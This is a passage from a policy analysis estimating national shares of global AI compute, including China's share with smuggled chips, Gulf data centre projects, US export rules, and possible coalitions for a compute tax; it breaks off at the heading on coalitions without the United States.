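These plans add up to about 9 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of today's world total. Only Sines was in the June 2026 records of large data centres, which include a planned site only if construction has started and it has a good chance of being completed. Of the 9 million, only the 32,000 at Sines, or about 0.4%, were operating.

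The South Korean project accounts for more than half of the total, and its reported budget is far too small for the planned capacity. Its backers spoke of spending up to $35 billion on three gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, and at that rate three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion. Either the $35 billion excludes most of the chips or the project will be much smaller than announced.

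American projects are also scaled back and delayed. The cluster list once showed Stargate Abilene growing to 2.2 gigawatts and 5.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Epoch AI now gives its final size as 824 megawatts and about a million H100-equivalents, although Microsoft is taking a separate expansion in Abilene that should add 1.5 million by late 2027. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for another large site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. New Carlisle reached 818,000 in October, four months later than Epoch AI had projected in June. But the United States already has enough running sites to maintain its share even if a few planned ones are cancelled.

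The European Union's main public effort is its AI gigafactory plan, which would support large computing clusters across the bloc. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare its progress with Abilene's. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest, and Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed. As of June 2026, more than a year after the plan was announced, construction had not begun on any gigafactory. The researchers attribute such gaps mainly to slow permits and grid connections.

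Projects that open later will also make up a smaller share of the world's compute, because the total is growing. The French projects in the table total about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's compute today. If they all open on time at the end of 2028, and the world total only doubles each year from about 50 million at the end of 2026, they will make up 1.2% of the total. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, they will make up less than 0.8%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have already passed one gigawatt.

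## Counting China

Credible estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from about 5% to 15%. The three main estimates come from Epoch AI, and they differ because they cover different chips at different times.

| What the estimate counts | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Chips located in China, including Chinese-made ones | 2022 to about mid-2026 | About 10% |
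| Known GPU clusters in China | May 2025 | 15% |

### From 5% to 10%

The ownership estimate counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought. It puts their share at just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million. Epoch AI found that this share had fallen over time.

Smuggled chips account for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of the world total, raises China's share to between 8% and 9%.

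The last percentage point or so could have several causes. The ownership estimate draws on Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, which tracks only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei, and so misses smaller ones such as Cambricon. The figures are also rounded. Finally, the smuggling estimate implies 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources, somewhat more than the ownership estimate shows. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 2 million, or just under 10%.

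The customs-based estimate probably already includes many of the smuggled chips. Selling them is illegal under American law but not under Chinese law, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

### From 10% to 15%

The cluster list's 15% is for May 2025, when the world had less compute. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it was about 11.7 million H100-equivalents then. China's stock was also smaller, but by a smaller proportion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents during 2025 and that Huawei made 800,000 chips. If Huawei's chips were as powerful on average as its 2026 models, they added about 470,000 H100-equivalents. If all these chips arrived evenly through the year, about 550,000 H100-equivalents came after May, so China had about 1.45 million in May, or 12% of the world total.

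The other three percentage points probably come from the list's uneven coverage. The Federal Reserve treats the list's Chinese figures as a lower bound, but the list also misses most American compute, so China's share could be below 15%. If the list included 18% of China's compute and 14% of everyone else's, a true share of 12% would appear as 15%.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways, from diversion out of supply chains and from resale in China.

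The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so about 50,000 may be missing.

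Epoch AI then reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated and raises it for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The true total is about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25% (Epoch AI's median), and 1.5 million if they detect 10%.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The assumed range for 2024 is 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The estimate then adds a margin for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

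| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's compute at the top of the combined range and about a third at the median.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI gets it by averaging random draws from the two estimates, so an error in one partly offsets an error in the other. But both estimates rely on press investigations and may include some of the same chips, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

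Other estimates are similar but offer only weak confirmation. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending an older estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's resale method also draws on that older estimate. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed a Georgetown University researcher who considers the known cases a minimum. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, concluded that its six-month sample of records almost certainly understates the volume.

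Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, each billion dollars bought roughly 56,000 to 65,000 H100-equivalents. At those prices, the gap represents 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, or about 30% of the median smuggling estimate. It would represent perhaps half as many if the importers declared grey-market prices, which can be twice the original ones. Part of the gap could also come from something other than smuggling, because countries sometimes record goods in transit differently. Still, this is a lot of compute for a single route, and it makes a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's range less likely.

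### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough for a chip to run without long waits. Chinese factories make little of it. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

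Half of the 1.5 million chips avoid the bottleneck by using slower memory. Huawei designed these to process the prompts users send to finished models, so counting them in H100-equivalents overstates their usefulness for training. Huawei's software also gets less performance out of its chips than Nvidia's does.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result using assumptions it called very aggressive. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and 2 million in 2026. Even then, Huawei's computing output would be only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI now believes Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, so forecasts of Chinese production can be too low. But Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly that even a large error in Huawei's chip count has little effect on China's share.

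If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei will make about 3% of them. China would need to add 3 million to keep a 10% share of the world's stock, so more than 2 million would have to come from imports, smuggling and smaller Chinese chipmakers.

### The stalled H200 imports

Legal imports could have filled part of that gap. In January 2026 the US export control agency, BIS, began considering case by case applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Each H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak computing rate as the H100, although it has more memory.

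Very few of the chips have arrived. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes congressional records that list the approvals, which run from December 2025 through May 2026, as "Approved, not shipped." In July, a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

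By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

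Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts its sales of those chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval.

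These numbers do not fit together well. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the reported number may be too high. Chips in storage are also not operating compute. Counting 80,000 as delivered adds less than 0.2 percentage points to China's share of the world's 45 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If all 600,000 exist and Beijing lets them in, they will add about 1.3 points.

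### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese developers also use chips that none of the three estimates assigns to China. Fortune (2025) repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia carrying hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. A count based on where chips are hosted assigns those chips to Malaysia.

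China's share would be higher if compute were counted by who uses it rather than who owns it. Every 450,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would add one percentage point. Epoch AI leaves this rented compute out of both its ownership and its smuggling estimates.

The United States has been closing off this route. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers who follow export controls, describe official guidance from May 2026 that requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is located. The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy and install abroad, but those companies could still generally rent chips from others. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries.

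The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in this unit is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. For an H100,

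1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is a low threshold for frontier training. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about 35 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. An operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked data centres, because their compute counts together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases.

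The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. This could slow both smuggling through Southeast Asia and the growth of data centres for Chinese customers.

If the rule works, China's share by user will fall. Its hosting share will stay the same at first, because the chips in Malaysia will remain there for other customers, but it could rise later, since Chinese developers who lose access to chips abroad will have more reason to buy Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well data centres check who their customers are. Exporters applying for H200 licences already have to list remote users with Chinese parent companies, and a tax on developers would need much the same records.

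### A low, central and high figure

The best central figure for China's hosting share is 10%. It comes from the same customs-based estimate as the American 72%, so the two shares are consistent and leave 18% for the rest of the world. It may be somewhat too high for the end of 2026. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and adds 880,000 from Huawei, 480,000 from smugglers (the same as in 2025) and 80,000 from H200s, it will have about 3.4 million, or 7% of a world total of 50 million. That calculation omits the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which is one reason to keep the 10% figure.

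A reasonable low figure for China's share at the end of 2026 is 5%. China would have about that much if the ownership estimate is right about its legal and domestic chips and smuggling has been at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The high figure is 15%, which requires smuggling near the top of that range through 2025 and enough new chips since then to keep pace with the rest of the world. Because China's share seems to be falling, 5% is more likely than 15%.

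When a coalition estimate raises or lowers China's share, most of the offsetting change should be in the shares of countries other than the United States. Smugglers mainly divert chips from buyers in third countries, so a higher Chinese total means that countries such as Malaysia have fewer chips than their import records suggest. With the American share fixed at 72%, all countries except the United States and China together have 23% in the low case for China, 18% in the central case and 13% in the high case.

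## Counting the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced about 11 gigawatts of AI data centres, roughly as much power as all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. Very little of that capacity is running. The Gulf probably has about 0.2% of the world's AI compute today, and its future share depends heavily on how many chips the United States lets it buy.

### Running, licensed and announced capacity

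Two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain, lead the construction. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns most of Humain, and the oil company Aramco has a 49% stake.

| Country | Operating in late 2026 | Chips licensed | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Small clusters only | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025), plus about 26,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft (September 2025) | 5 gigawatts (May 2025) |
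| Saudi Arabia | Small clusters only | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain (November 2025) | More than 6 gigawatts (September 2026) |
| Qatar | Small clusters at most | Unknown | Perhaps 0.5 gigawatts (December 2025) |

According to Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, the US Commerce Department authorised both companies to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether the companies share that limit or each have their own. Together they could buy about 88,000 H100-equivalents if they share it and 175,000 if they don't, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's 45 million.

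Qatar's half a gigawatt is a rough estimate based on announced spending. Its state-backed AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield in December 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a cost of $37.9 billion for one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, so $20 billion would buy about 530 megawatts if all of it went into similar sites in Qatar.

Operating capacity is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. None of the 39 large sites running in June 2026 was in the Gulf. The American, Chinese and allied shares estimated above leave at most 8% of world compute for the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia and everywhere else.

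The licences suggest a much smaller figure for the Gulf. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates and licences to ship 60,400 more, or about 26,000 H100-equivalents in total. Some of G42's and Humain's licensed chips are probably running too, along with older chips at universities and oil companies. A Gulf total of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the world's compute, seems reasonable, but the number could easily be half or double that.

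### What the American licences require

The United States extended its chip controls to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several other countries in 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips there.

To get the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Emirati ambassador said in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) that the first Nvidia shipments arrived in May 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers Gulf data centres that serve Chinese companies.

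US limits on licensed chips could delay the largest projects. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 state-of-the-art Nvidia chips a year for the Emirates. If the chips are Blackwells, that is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, just enough to fill the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Expanding to one gigawatt would take another 1.77 million H100-equivalents, or about 700,000 Blackwells, which would take seven years to acquire at that rate. Nvidia's more powerful Rubin chips would shorten the wait, but unless the United States raises the limit, the site could still open on time without enough chips to fill it.

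### Who owns and uses the main sites

**Stargate UAE.** The U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. Epoch AI believes G42 will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. A tax based on where chips are or who owns them would therefore not cover the site unless the UAE joined the coalition, but a tax on developers could cover OpenAI through the United States.

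Epoch AI listed the site at zero megawatts on 18 November 2026. It expects 200 megawatts, or 253,000 H100-equivalents, in December and the full gigawatt, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028. These dates are somewhat uncertain, because the latest satellite image in Epoch AI's record is from November 2025, before the war, and shows two partly built halls. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is also more than a year late.

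**Humain.** The Saudi company has several early-stage projects. In September, construction had begun on the first 100 megawatts of its 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius has signed up as the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). In October, Humain invited bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, with an option for 200 (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). A 6-gigawatt campus had only reached the selection of an infrastructure contractor in September (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

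Humain has ordered far fewer chips than its planned data centers could hold. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts its October expansion at about 27,000 GPUs, which Humain will install from late 2026 into 2027. If they were all Blackwells, they would add about 68,000 H100-equivalents. The Rubin chips due in 2027 will raise the total somewhat. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the expansion's 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

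Humain's borrowing shows the same gap. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that Humain signed on 8 November. One, of up to $373 million, pays for grid connections that could serve one gigawatt, and the other, of up to $293 million, pays for about 25 megawatts of GPUs. At Epoch AI's projected cost per megawatt for the first phase of Stargate UAE, 25 megawatts would cost about $950 million including buildings, so even this small installation probably needs other funding.

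A tax on American companies' worldwide chip holdings would reach Amazon's and Microsoft's chips in the Gulf even if no Gulf state joined the coalition. Amazon owns the chips in its Gulf data centres and rents them to cloud customers, and Microsoft owns the chips it brought to the Emirates under its licences. Amazon's new Saudi region will have three groups of data centres and cost $5.3 billion, and it is due to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). That sum would buy about 140 megawatts of AI compute at Stargate UAE's projected cost, but Amazon will presumably spend much of it on ordinary cloud services.

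### What the war with Iran changed

In the war that began in February 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two sources told Reuters the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

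The Straits Times reports that the Emirates are revising the 5-gigawatt plan. Four people familiar with it said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. The first gigawatt should go ahead on its original site with some added protection, but Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule of the rest. Insurance will probably also cost more, because insurers now have to account for missile strikes.

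Developers might still be able to train frontier models there if the sites were spread out, since private fibre can link several data centres. But spreading them out could make the compute harder to count. Underground halls are less visible in satellite images, so an outside estimator would have to rely more on chip licences and electricity use.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned despite the war. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain also considered its plan for more than 6 gigawatts on schedule and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, but the contracts and loans that Humain signed in the autumn support them to some extent. Power could be a longer-lasting constraint than the war. According to Zanon (2026),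 in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the Abu Dhabi project at full size could use electricity equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand.

### How large the Gulf's share could become

The table below projects the Gulf's share at the end of 2028, starting from a world total of 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The projects under way are the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE and 284 megawatts at Humain. Humain's total consists of the 84 megawatts with Nvidia and the first 100 megawatts at each of two sites, Oxagon and Riyadh. Each megawatt counts as 2,021 H100-equivalents, the ratio Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE at one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* implies a similar ratio, 2,100, for a Texas site due in late 2028.

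| Gulf capacity at the end of 2028 | H100-equivalents | Share if world compute doubles each year (to 200 million) | Share if it grows 2.5-fold each year (to 312 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sites only | 0.1 million | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Present sites and half the projects under way | 1.4 million | 0.70% | 0.45% |
| Present sites and all projects under way | 2.7 million | 1.35% | 0.86% |
| Half of the announced 11 gigawatts | 11 million | 5.6% | 3.6% |
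| All of the announced 11 gigawatts | 22 million | 11% | 7.1% |

If every project under way opens on time, the Gulf will have about 1% of the world's compute, close to what the announced French projects would add by the same date. Without new sites, its share will fall from 0.2% today to 0.05% or less, because the rest of the world will keep building.

The last two rows are an upper bound. Epoch AI expects only one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi by the start of 2028, so reaching the full 11 gigawatts would require adding roughly ten more in a single year. If the same sites opened in the 2030s, their newer chips would provide more computing power per megawatt, but the world total would also be much larger.

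### Why the Gulf matters more than its share

Most of the Gulf's new compute, unlike Europe's, will be in a few very large sites that could host frontier training. At one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have more computing power than Colossus 2, the world's largest site, has today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, and Stargate UAE would have about 80% of that.

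The Gulf could also expand quickly if a tax drove developers out of other countries. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists abundant energy and rapid construction among the UAE's advantages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE alongside the United States as the most attractive place for a new data centre, though a long delay caused by war would lower it to fourth. Gulf governments have another reason to stay out of a coalition, because they own or control the companies that would gain the business. A government with a sovereign wealth fund could also subsidise developers who moved there.

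Cheap energy may give the Gulf states only a small advantage. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel out that advantage, and the war has probably made financing and trust harder to secure in the Gulf. A tax larger than these cost differences could still make an untaxed site attractive.

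The strongest reason to discount the Gulf is that it depends on American chips. Suppose it had 1% of world compute and the United States stopped issuing export licences. With world compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the Gulf's share would fall to 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two, even if every existing chip kept running. China could not easily replace the American chips, since Huawei's output is small and Chinese developers want Huawei's chips themselves. The United States could therefore make payment of the tax a condition of each licence.

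That leverage would help only a coalition that included the United States, and only if the American government was willing to use it. The same government promoted the Abu Dhabi campus. American companies will be among the campus's main users and suppliers, and they would have good reason to lobby for an exemption.

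## Adding up the coalitions that might form

The United States could cover about 82% of the world's AI compute by joining with its allies, or the same share by joining with China. A coalition of every country except the United States would cover only about 28%. The table below adds up the central estimates of hosting share from the regional counts. The allies are the European Union, with 4% of world compute, and the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, with 6% together.

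| Coalition | Sum of shares (%) | Coverage | Plausible range | Coverage of the largest sites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 72% | 68–78% | 93% |
| United States and allies | 72 + 4 + 6 | 82% | 76–90% | About 93% |
| United States, allies and the Gulf | 72 + 4 + 6 + 0.2 | 82% | 76–90% | About 93% |
| United States and China | 72 + 10 | 82% | 76–90% | 95% |
| European Union | 4 | 4% | 2–5% | Under 1% |
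| Every country except the United States and China | 100 − 72 − 10 | 18% | 10–24% | 5% |

The ranges start from 68–78% for the United States, 5–15% for China and 5–15% for the allies. For the United States and China together, adding the two low figures and the two high ones would give 73% to 93%. But that assumes both estimates are wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. The table treats the errors as independent, so they combine as

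√(4² + 5²) ≈ 6 points down and √(6² + 5²) ≈ 8 points up,

which gives 76% to 90%. Even this is probably a little too wide. The shares have to add up to 100%, so if the United States has more than the estimate, somebody else has less. The inputs are judgements, though, and the ranges have no exact probability attached.

Older figures fall inside these ranges. The cluster data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* imply shares of 69% for the United States, 18% for China and 4% for the European Union in July 2025. The United States and China together had 86%. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, implies 90% for the two combined. Both sources draw on Epoch AI's data, so they only weakly confirm the ranges.

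The last column counts only the 39 large sites operating in June 2026, a list that probably exaggerates the American share.

The coalitions that cover 82% leave different countries outside. If the United States joins with its allies, the untaxed 18% is China's 10% plus 8% spread across the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. If it joins with China, its allies are outside instead. A coalition of the United States, its allies and China would cover 92%.

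### The United States alone

Several AI taxes are under discussion in Congress. They are meant to help displaced workers or share the industry's wealth, and none of the main ones targets catastrophic risk.

The closest proposal to a compute tax is an excise tax on data centre operators, which Senator Ron Wyden published as a draft in October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the revenue would fund help for workers, and the same package would remove several tax breaks for data centres. Because the operators would owe the tax, it could cover both training models and running finished ones. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported a similar idea, an excise tax on the energy data centres use.

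Other proposals would do less to discourage risky training. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax AI companies on their tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. The rates start at 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue, and rise if unemployment exceeds 5%. A developer would owe little while training a model and more once customers used it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Because it would be charged only once, this tax would not change the cost of the next training run.

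*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists these and many other options for local, state and federal governments. One is a fee on exported AI chips, which the United States could use to try to tax compute beyond its borders. However, the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and chips packaged in Taiwan can reach other buyers without passing through the United States. A licence fee might survive a legal challenge where a tax would not, though companies would certainly contest it.

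A national tax would have some political advantages. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation bills cannot include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a flat charge per chip-hour would be easier to pass this way than a requirement for safety evaluations.

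Still, support in polls has not produced a federal law. Wyden's party was in the minority when he published his draft, and a president can veto a reconciliation bill. States can act sooner. Faivre and Cen write that Virginia's tax appears to be the first in America tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a developer can avoid a state tax without leaving the country.

The best-known objection to a compute tax is that business would move elsewhere. ITIF argues that an American tax would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide, and it names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as countries that already attract data centres or want to. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer for the future* also warns that the United States would become less competitive.

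ITIF's claim amounts to a leakage rate close to 100%, but ITIF doesn't estimate how much compute would move. A tenth of American compute is about 7% of the world's total. The countries outside the United States, its allies and China have only about 8%, so they would have to nearly double their compute to absorb that much.

ITIF also argues that a compute tax is unnecessary to protect government revenue. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and that share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. This is a reasonable argument against taxing compute to replace payroll taxes, but a risk tax would be worth having even if the government gave all the money back.

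In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues from theory that when capital can move or expand easily, taxing it reduces investment until the remaining capital earns its old return, and workers bear the cost through lower wages. He suggests that the best tax rate on compute may even be negative, meaning a subsidy. He bases this on Pigou's principle of subsidizing activities that benefit others and taxing those that harm them. The same principle would support a tax if frontier training imposes large expected harms, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of those harms.

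Some proposals have a tax base that is hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks how a tax office would identify one token when companies can divide and rearrange data in endless ways. A charge per chip-hour largely avoids this problem because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

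### Adding the allies and the Gulf

Adding the allies would raise coverage from 72% to 82%. The share of the world's compute outside the coalition would fall from 28% to 18%, a drop of more than a third.

Most proposals for allied cooperation have been about building compute, as in the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Christoph's plan to price frontier AI on the model of carbon markets comes closest to a joint charge, but it is addressed to the international community rather than to an alliance. Christoph sees a window of two to three years for reform, while export controls, industrial policy and record investment are reshaping the supply of compute. After that, more concentrated AI capabilities would make reform much harder.

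If more compute ends up in the United States, a coalition that includes the United States will cover more of the world's total, but its prospects will depend even more on the US government.

The allies also have reason to hesitate, because many of them are trying to attract large AI sites and a tax would make those projects more expensive. One compromise would be to exempt sites too small for frontier training. This would spare most of the compute that the allies have today, but their planned campuses would still be taxed.

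The Gulf states currently add only 0.2 percentage points, too little to change the rounded total. The reason to include them is the compute they might build. The United States could use its chip licences to bring them in, but no one has publicly proposed this.

### The United States and China

The closest proposal to a Chinese–American coalition is much stricter than a tax. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, want the two countries to lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Their agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could proceed safely. It relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

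A tax would require less of both governments, since frontier training could continue, but it would be harder to verify in one respect, because either government could return the revenue to developers as a subsidy. Suppose China charged a developer $25 million for a training run, then gave it a $25 million discount on electricity. The tax would appear in the accounts, but the developer would have no reason to train less. Inspectors would therefore have to examine public support for AI companies as well as chips and tax payments, and the two countries already disagree about industrial subsidies in many other sectors.

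A Chinese company might also leave some chips undeclared, because registering them for the tax could reveal that the company obtained them in breach of US export controls. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute and their owners do not declare them, the coalition's coverage will fall from 82% of the world's compute to about 79%. An amnesty could solve this, but the United States would have to forgive violations it is now prosecuting.

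American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts Chinese companies' use of chips even in third countries. A shared tax would probably require a broader political settlement in which the United States stopped trying to limit China's compute. For now, this is therefore the least likely of the coalitions that would cover 82%, even though only two countries would have to sign.

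### Coalitions without the United States

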